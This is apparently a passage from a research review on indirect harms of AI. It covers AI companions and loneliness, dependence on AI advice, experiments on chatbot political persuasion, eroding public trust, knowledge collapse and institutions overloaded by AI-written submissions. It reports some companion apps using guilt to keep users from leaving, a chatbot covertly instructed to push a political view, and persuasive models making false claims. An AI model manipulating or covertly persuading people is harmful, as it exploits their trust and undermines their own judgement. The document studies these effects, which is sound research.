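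People who know that a chatbot is a machine may still sense a mind behind its words, and so trust it as they would a friend or an expert. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people easily sense a mind behind fluent conversation because it has nearly always come from a person.

The evidence on AI companions and loneliness conflicts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, largely because people felt heard. But in the longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged reported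 lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

These results can both be true, since a chatbot's company may help for an evening but reduce time with friends over a year. But Zhang and colleagues did not assign anyone to use a companion, and they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people might have turned to the chatbot after their friends moved away. The links were also weak, and heavy use in the first survey did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the participants dropped out, and those who were unhappier at the start were more likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment cannot fully make up for so many missing participants.

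Randomised trials avoid some of these problems and have found less harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the claim that companions are inherently addictive, though people assigned to a companion may differ from those who seek one out. The paper also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep people from ending conversations. Deliberate manipulation of this kind is closer to misuse than to an indirect effect of AI.

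Dependence on AI does not always come with loneliness. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes users whom researchers call "satisfied dependents". They are less lonely than other users but show more signs of problematic use. If a study measured only loneliness, their use would look like a success. These users may also be badly hurt if the company changes or closes the service, as some users of the companion app Replika were.

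### The person who always follows advice

Amodei's essay describes a person whom an AI tells what to say and do. The case is difficult because the person's life goes well. For example, a man might wear an earpiece through which an AI chooses his job, his diet and the jokes that make his wife laugh. He is healthy, solvent and popular, and he chose to wear the earpiece and can take it out whenever he likes.

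There are good reasons to think he has lost something. His wife has fallen for a sense of humour that isn't his, and he can take little credit for his promotion. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering them if it substitutes its own judgements for theirs. Oberman's measure of security provides a reason that doesn't depend on pride. Because the man always follows the advice, he can be sure of nothing unless the adviser stays benevolent. Oberman connects this to the republican idea of freedom, on which the servant of a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. A software update or a new owner could likewise ruin the man's life.

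On the other side, the man chose this arrangement, and it works. Monks take vows of obedience, and few people think that makes them victims. He might pass every test that Sharma and colleagues set, with true beliefs, values of his own and actions that match them. By Oberman's index, he would also be better off than he was alone. He may even still take pride in what he does while following a good deal of instruction. A cellist in an orchestra plays notes that someone else wrote, at a speed someone else sets, and is rightly proud of the concert. Wealthy people have always paid for good advice, and it seems harsh to call it a loss when everybody else can have it too.

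These comparisons defend the man less well than they first seem to. The cellist chose music, practised for years and can play something else on Sunday, and the monk has to work at keeping his vow. The man with the earpiece no longer uses his own judgement on anything, even whether to keep wearing the earpiece, since it advises him on that too. He did consent at first, but after ten years it is hard to tell whether he still does or has just never been advised to stop. This extreme case is therefore a real loss, even if he is happy, but most heavy use of advice is very different. Someone who sometimes refuses advice on things that matter to him, and could manage without it, has given up very little, even if he asks for it often.

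Amodei's assumption that the advice produces a good life is also doubtful for now, though better models may change this. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. According to Sharma and colleagues, that study found no clear lasting benefit to their well-being. It is also unclear whether the people closest to Amodei's case today are choosing freely among good options. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first, and in about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user seemed to have no working support from other people.

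## Shared knowledge and public debate

Someone with a false belief can often correct it by asking other people, as long as some of them know better and she can tell which ones. Societies depend on the same two conditions. A society's epistemic health is how well it produces, checks and shares knowledge, and how well its members can tell which sources to trust.

Suppose the tap water in a town starts to taste of metal. A chemist at the waterworks tests samples and finds lead. A university laboratory repeats the test and gets the same result, and the local paper prints it. Residents believe the laboratory and ignore a salesman selling a useless filter door to door. Hardly any of them could test for lead themselves, so if they trusted the salesman more, the two tests and the newspaper report would do them no good.

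Two years before ChatGPT, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) offered an early framework for studying this in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. They used workshops on imagined crises to study "epistemic security", a society's ability to protect the processes that give it reliable information. The threats they listed include competition for attention, closed communities that reject unwelcome information, and technology that makes it harder to judge a source. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, adds realistic fakes and growing distrust of governments and news media. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a guide for supporters of independent media, distinguishes the stability of the whole information system from the quality of particular content. For example, a local newspaper might publish only accurate articles and still be close to bankruptcy.

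AI could make societies worse at working out what is true by persuading people of things, making them doubt good evidence, or drawing them all towards the same answers. Researchers have tested persuasion far more than the other two.

### Persuasion in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, usually for about nine minutes, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. On average, a persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points toward the model's position compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Among people who talked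 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring, or from conversation over a single written message. In the much larger British experiments, however, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message.

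About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Newer models may have more true claims to draw on, but anyone who trains a model purely to persuade could still spread errors unintentionally.

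In the same week of December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published a similar study in *Nature* about candidates in real elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Waldron reports shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising at under one percentage point of votes, though points on an attitude scale are not equivalent to votes. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial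 intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding this from them.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most later returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

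| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write about 50 words at a time and take a minute and a half over each reply, as the debaters did. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words and replied almost immediately. It seems to win mainly by supplying more information more quickly, so it might have less of an advantage in a spoken debate.

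Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore benefit considerably from AI without changing anyone's mind. Signing a petition is easy, though, and the results may not apply to actions that take more effort.

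### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation that they might not otherwise have had. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

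The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open argument with a chatbot moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the secret campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The people who did see the arguments changed their views only a little more, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a debate. Users of the secretly persuasive version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would matter to a company with competitors.

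Few people bring up elections with AI models unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% included a request for a recommendation on how to vote.

These results should reduce the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by changing a chatbot's instructions. They are less reassuring about other methods, such as a company training a political slant into the model or a party filling the web with material that chatbots then repeat. The experiment also used deliberately restrained instructions, on an issue chosen because opinions about it should be easy to change. Open persuasion still worked as well as ever once people were in the conversation. Whether that matters at a national scale depends on how many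 people will argue with a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

### From propaganda to lost trust

Bengio and colleagues classify influence and manipulation as malicious use, which is right for a propaganda campaign. Suppose the owner of a waterworks pays for 500 AI-run accounts that pose as residents on a town's message board and insist that the water's taste hasn't changed. The owner intends to deceive people, and the site's managers can remove the accounts and the police can question the owner.

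The message board may not recover so easily. Once people learn about the 500 accounts, they start to wonder whether everyone else on it is real. When a real resident posts a photograph of brown water, three people ask whether she is a robot, and she doesn't post again. The owner wanted people to believe that the water was safe and didn't care whether they believed each other. Their loss of trust in each other is therefore an indirect effect of his campaign, and much of the distrust remains after he has gone.

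Trust can fall even without a disinformation campaign. People treat effort as a rough sign of sincerity, but if AI writes a large share of what they read, a polished letter to the editor no longer shows that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it. This weakens the sign even if every letter is honest.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for an advantage that fakes give dishonest people. The better the public understands that convincing fakes exist, the easier it is to deny a true recording. If a microphone catches the owner of a town's waterworks saying "don't test the east side until the summer", he can claim, without proof, that AI made the clip. It may be enough that some residents decide they can't tell whether it's real. His lie is deliberate, but the general doubt that makes it useful is an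 indirect effect of AI, and it can exist even if nobody in the town has made a fake.

Politicians have tried to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd meeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed it, so the claim was easy to disprove. It would be much harder to show that the only recording of a private conversation was real if there were no witnesses.

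In the main experimental test, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of something embarrassing that a politician had really said, and some then saw the politician's claim that the story was false. Politicians who made this claim won back some support, and more than those who apologized or stayed silent. But the claim made little difference when participants had watched a video of the scandal instead of reading about it.

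That result was encouraging, but the data are from 2020 to 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. People had good reason then to think video was hard to fake. They have less reason now, so video may now protect less well against false denials.

Other experiments show how people also come to doubt things that are true. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The video made more people unsure whether Obama had said it, but did not convince more of them that he had. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi put the label "AI-generated" on headlines shown to nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. The label made people less likely to believe headlines, even those that were true or written by humans.

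This kind of doubt can be worse than the fakes. Suppose 95 of every 100 videos are real. Someone who believes them all makes five mistakes. Someone who is suspicious but can't tell which videos are fake might reject half of them at random. She would then reject 47 or 48 real videos and still believe two or three fakes, making about 50 mistakes. Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Hugo Mercier argued along these lines in 2022 that getting people to accept reliable information usually does more good than getting them to reject false information. The doubter does so much worse only because fakes are rare in this example. If half of all videos were fake, rejecting half at random would lead to no more mistakes than believing them all.

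Some people may stop trying to find out what is true because checking seems hopeless, which Grey and Segerie call "epistemic learned helplessness". Honest people also have to spend time proving that their material is real. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes measuring this "verification load", along with how long a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic. Both measures would be more informative than counting fakes, which shows very little about how much people have come to doubt.

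Doubt is useful, however, when it leads people to check a better source. For example, a mother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her daughter can hang up and call her daughter back. Doubt does harm when people have no such source to check, or no longer believe it when they do.

### Fewer sources

AI could also narrow what a society knows, even if its answers are accurate. People who search the web see a list of pages by different writers and usually open one or two. A chatbot gives a single answer, and millions of people may get nearly the same one. The people who wrote the original pages then lose readers, along with the advertising income or thanks that made writing worthwhile.

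Programmers have also posted less in public since chatbots arrived, much like the gardeners whose forum emptied. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. The decline went beyond simple or repeated questions, so the public lost good answers as well.

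Other websites are losing readers too. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. Later that year, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and attributed the drop to AI answers and social video. AI summaries appear more often for some kinds of searches than others, so Pew's comparison doesn't isolate their effect, but this doesn't easily explain why so few people clicked on the summaries' sources.

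*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces checking. The paper argues that generative systems have no internal way to test their claims. This is less true now that many chatbots search the web and link to their sources. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that AI sources should be falsifiable as well as competent. Links help make AI claims falsifiable, but only if some people follow them.

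### Knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), the economist Andrew Peterson modelled how AI might lead to knowledge collapse, a gradual narrowing of the information that people have available and think worth looking for. As an invented example, suppose yellow leaves on tomato plants come from overwatering in 80 of 100 cases, a missing mineral in 15 and a new virus in five. An AI always gives the most likely cause, while gardeners who investigate for themselves find the three causes in their true proportions. Each year, 100 gardeners each learn one cause and remember it, and a newcomer asks ten of them.

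| Gardeners who ask the AI | Remember overwatering | Remember the mineral | Remember the virus | Chance that the newcomer hears of the virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 42% |
| 60 | 92 | 6 | 2 | 19% |
| 80 | 96 | 3 | 1 | 10% |

The AI's answer is the best single guess, and each gardener who accepts it saves an afternoon. But newcomers hear less and less about the other causes, so investigating seems to them like a waste of time, and more of them ask the AI. The number of gardeners who ask it might rise from 60 to 80, and if the virus then spreads, hardly anyone will recognise it.

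In Peterson's model, people choose between a full search and a cheaper AI source that covers only the middle of the range of knowledge. With his standard settings, making the AI source 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The settings are arbitrary, so this figure isn't a forecast. People in the model can prevent this loss of accuracy if they recognise how valuable rare knowledge is and keep looking for it.

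The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI covers only the middle. A good chatbot in 2026 will describe the tomato virus to anyone who asks what else could be wrong, and may ask for a photograph first. It also helps people who would never have spent an afternoon investigating. The danger depends on how often people stop at the first answer, and on whether anyone still examines enough sick plants to discover the next virus.

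People often confuse knowledge collapse with model collapse, which happens to AI models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each new model trains on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first and the output eventually turns to nonsense. After nine rounds, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can largely avoid the problem by keeping the original human text and adding the AI text to it. Developers now train on a great deal of AI-written material and their models keep improving, so the predicted collapse hasn't happened. But solving model collapse wouldn't prevent knowledge collapse, because even if a model's training data is perfect, its users may still accept the first answer and look no further.

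### How similar writing and ideas have become

Recent measurements support the claim that AI makes people's output more alike, at least in the short term. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore bring less variety than one would expect.

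People's ideas and writing also become somewhat more alike when they use the models. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) re-examined experiments in which people thought up ideas with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine people working separately with ChatGPT came up with the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 Indians and Americans write about subjects such as food and festivals, and found that AI suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

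There are signs outside the laboratory that AI is making scientific papers more alike. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "delves" that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts, and estimated that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Similar phrasing doesn't mean similar thinking, but a narrower range of research topics is more worrying. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower. Most of that AI was older, specialised software, which works best where there is already plenty of data. Chatbots might widen the range again or narrow it further.

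Some sameness in people's ideas is good, such as agreement on the safe dose of paracetamol. Sameness does more harm where a society needs many different attempts, as in art or early research. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether they drift back to their own ideas.

### Reasons for optimism

Early in 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The predicted flood of deceptive AI content mostly didn't arrive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive. Many of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations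 now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The 2024 elections are therefore weak evidence about the next ones, though they are better evidence that such predictions tend to overlook how hard it is to get people's attention.

People also resist persuaders they distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The chatbot in that experiment was correcting economic misconceptions, so the distrust that protects people from propaganda can also keep them from giving up false beliefs.

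When people listen, AI can be very good at correcting false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that answered the particular evidence they gave. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The result has held up, with Velez and colleagues citing an average drop of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Waldron reports that the effect also occurs when people think they are talking to a human expert, so it doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines.

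In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is encouraged by the finding that facts persuade best, because a society where evidence changes minds is in better shape than many people feared. He also considers the pessimistic view that rival sides will compete to find, distort or invent facts until facts lose their value, but he thinks they would lose only some of it. His optimism is reasonable for chatbots that try to be accurate, but other experiments have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot helps or harms people's understanding depends heavily on its instructions, which most users can't see.

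AI may also help people who disagree talk to each other. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran trials with more than 5,000 British people, mostly in small groups discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote down an opinion, and an AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The AI also gave weight to minority objections when it revised the statements.

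That trial used a model from 2022, so a current one could probably draft better statements. Getting people to take part is harder. The volunteers had agreed to discuss politics with strangers and had no reason to distrust the mediator. A town council that used such a system to settle a dispute about the waterworks would first have to convince residents that nobody at the waterworks had written the system's instructions.

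## Institutions that run on human judgement

An institution can fail even if every AI tool in and around it works well. Overload happens when AI makes it easy to send in applications, complaints, court filings, papers or code, but checking them still takes skilled people's time. Hollowing out happens when an institution hands its decisions to AI and loses the people who could explain, contest or change them, as in the invented benefits office. Overload can also cause hollowing out, because the quickest way to clear a backlog is to let AI do the checking.

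### When submissions double and checking doesn't

Suppose a housing ombudsman, an official who settles disputes between tenants and landlords, gets 100 complaints a week. Her staff can examine up to 110, and they find 60 of the 100 justified. Then tenants start writing complaints with a chatbot, which describes their problems accurately and cites the right rules, and complaints double to 200 a week. Only 20 of the extra 100 are justified, because many come from people with small or doubtful grievances who were put off when writing a complaint took an evening.

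The staff can still examine only 110 complaints a week, so the backlog grows by 90 a week. After a year, 4,680 complaints are waiting, and a new one waits about ten months to be examined. The ombudsman also helps fewer people, because only 40% of complaints are now justified. The 110 that her staff examine each week include about 44 justified ones, down from 60.

| Situation | Complaints examined per week | Justified complaints upheld per week |
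|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 100 | 60 |
| After the chatbot, same staff and methods | 110 | 44 |
| Same staff, about half the time per complaint, missing a quarter of the justified ones | 200 | 60 |
| Twice the staff | 200 | 80 |

If the ombudsman had twice the staff, the chatbot would be a clear gain, because 20 more tenants a week would get what they are owed. She could also use AI to find the most promising complaints. If it did this perfectly, her existing staff could uphold all 80. Overload therefore depends on whether AI reduces the work of checking complaints as fast as it reduces the work of writing them.

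### Courts, journals and code since 2025

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI made up, usually a citation of a judgment that doesn't exist. It held 509 cases by early November 2025. This number doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and courts have started to look harder for them.

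In most of these cases someone caught the mistake, so the harm was wasted time. But in June 2025 an appeals court in Georgia threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on two judgments that didn't exist. Later that year, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings containing serious errors. Inventing a citation is a malfunction, and a lawyer's failure to check it is negligence. The indirect effect is that judges can no longer assume a normal-looking citation is real, so they have to spend more time checking honest filings too.

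Scientists who use AI also submit more papers. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Authors who seemed to have started using AI posted about a third more papers on a large physics and computing site, and over half more on sites for biology and social science. The study also found that complex writing, which used to be a weak sign of a good paper, had become a sign of a worse one among papers written with AI. Editors who relied on that sign, perhaps without knowing it, now have less evidence of a paper's quality.

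The detection company Pangram estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of about 76,000 peer reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference. Even if its detector is accurate, this doesn't show harm, because an AI review may be better than one by a tired human. In a trial at the previous year's conference, an AI privately pointed out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers, and 27% of those who got this feedback improved their reviews. But GPTZero, another detection company, found about 100 invented references that reviewers had missed in roughly 50 papers accepted by a rival conference, NeurIPS. Those papers were about 1% of the ones accepted, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong.

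*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer submitted twice as many changes, and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise. However, the same share of twice as many changes still means twice as many to undo, and developers can partly meet a quota by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

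Volunteer projects have a harder time because anyone can send them work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In January 2026, he stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of false reports written with AI. By mid-2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real flaw. But he praised a researcher who had used AI to find dozens of real bugs in curl, so the problem was people sending reports without checking them.

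The evidence of bad decisions is better in hiring. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied a website where freelancers apply for jobs. Before chatbots, a tailored application was a sign that the applicant would do good work, and employers paid attention to it. Since then, employers have been able to learn very little from it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that losing this sign makes employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from an economic model fitted to the site's data, not from a direct count.

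### How an institution could hollow out

The best-known argument about hollowing out comes from two law professors, Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions last because experienced people pass on what they know, because the people who decide can be held to account and can question the rules, and because colleagues have enough in common to argue in good faith.
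2. AI erodes expertise. Once it seems good enough, employers use it to replace people and save money, and nobody passes on the know-how.
3. AI short-circuits decisions. It buries the rules in software, leaves moral choices to developers and removes people who might have objected.
4. AI isolates people, who then get less practice at dealing with those who differ from them.
5. Safeguards will not prevent this, because people under pressure to save time or money will weaken them.
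6. An institution that can't adapt and has lost its legitimacy cannot survive.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they kept that phrase when they revised their abstract in June 2026.

Most of the damage AI does to institutions that run on human judgement would be indirect. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* argues that AI usually does this damage while working exactly as intended.

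Hartzog and Silbey's account of what institutions need is standard sociology and fairly easy to accept. Their evidence that AI erodes expertise is weaker. They cite a survey in which office workers reported thinking less critically when they used AI, but trials of its effect on individual skills have had mixed results. They also write that AI can "only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas, a claim that is hard to defend after a year in which AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

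One example of human judgement in decisions is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported American missiles in 1983. He judged it a false alarm and disobeyed orders to report it. A machine with the same orders would probably have passed the alarm on. This one case can't show how often human disobedience helps, since people also ignore real alarms.

Between 2013 and 2015, the state of Michigan let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without human review. The state later re-examined 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It had reportedly cut about a third of the unemployment agency's staff when it introduced the system, which probably made it harder for the accused to find someone who could correct a mistake. The software was much cruder than today's AI, and the false accusations were a malfunction, but the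 case supports the idea that an agency with fewer staff takes longer to notice and fix one.

The evidence that AI isolates people at work is thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients thought the sender less creative or capable, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy. These results show irritation with bad work, which people also felt before AI. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for the legal site Jotwell, still thinks isolation is probably the hardest of their charges to dispute, but he questions the cause. He compares AI to an accelerant on a house that is already burning, because public trust in institutions had been falling for years and many of their own members had stopped accepting their rules and hierarchies.

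Nobody has yet shown that AI destroyed an institution, so the "death sentence" prediction depends heavily on the claim that safeguards will fail. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson under which a person would stay accountable for each decision, staff would be able to check that the system works, and agencies would keep AI out of places where it weakens their legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey accept that this could work in theory but don't expect people to resist shortcuts for long. They may be right about many offices, but some organisations have kept up expensive precautions for decades, as airlines have with pilot training. Their argument is therefore much stronger as a case that AI poses a serious risk to institutions under financial pressure than as a case that it will certainly destroy all institutions.

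### From short-sighted policy to lost capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to explain why institutions would let this happen. "Policy myopia" means dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow problems that matter more. The paper is about a world around 2049 in which AI matches people at most mental work, and its chain has five links:

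1. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events seem more urgent than slow ones.
2. Institutions move money and experts from prevention to emergencies.
3. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to AI, so institutions delegate more decisions.
4. People who no longer decide lose the ability to do so. Below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution under pressure will pay.
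5. The AI systems continue to pursue the values of the year in which somebody specified them, and nobody is able to contest this.

There is good evidence that policy is short-sighted, but little of that evidence concerns AI. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. AI could make policy more short-sighted by amplifying dramatic news, or less so by making slow problems easier to see. Sahoo assumes that AI will make it more short-sighted.

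Institutions can forget how to do things. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, and discovered that it no longer knew how to make it. According to government auditors, the responsible agency had kept few records, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost about $69 million. The case counts against the claim that such losses are permanent, but the agency recovered because it badly needed the material and could not buy it elsewhere. An office whose AI continues to produce acceptable decisions would have less reason to pay to relearn how to make them itself.

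Sahoo relies on argument and a simulation for the later links. In the simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and some attention is reserved for important problems. These numbers depend on the equations and settings Sahoo chose, so they show that the links fit together but are not a forecast. It is still plausible that institutions might fail to protect skills they rarely use, and one proposed remedy, a prevention budget that cannot be spent on emergencies, would make sense even without AI.

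### Mathematics: correct answers and a damaged field?

Mathematics is a hard case for the worry about hollowing out, because the AI's work is excellent and a computer can often check it. In early September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI.

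Tao and the other medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could help people understand mathematics, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They consider solving a problem a proxy for the real aim of understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution usually contained new methods, which others spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies often rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists fear that if answers arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, the process by which mathematicians pass ideas to each other will break down.

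People can also learn from a problem they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He got nowhere near a proof, but he learned a lot. He started by subtracting neighbouring cubes from each other. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have the differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He then discovered that the differences eventually become constant for every power, and that for nth powers the constant is n!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n.

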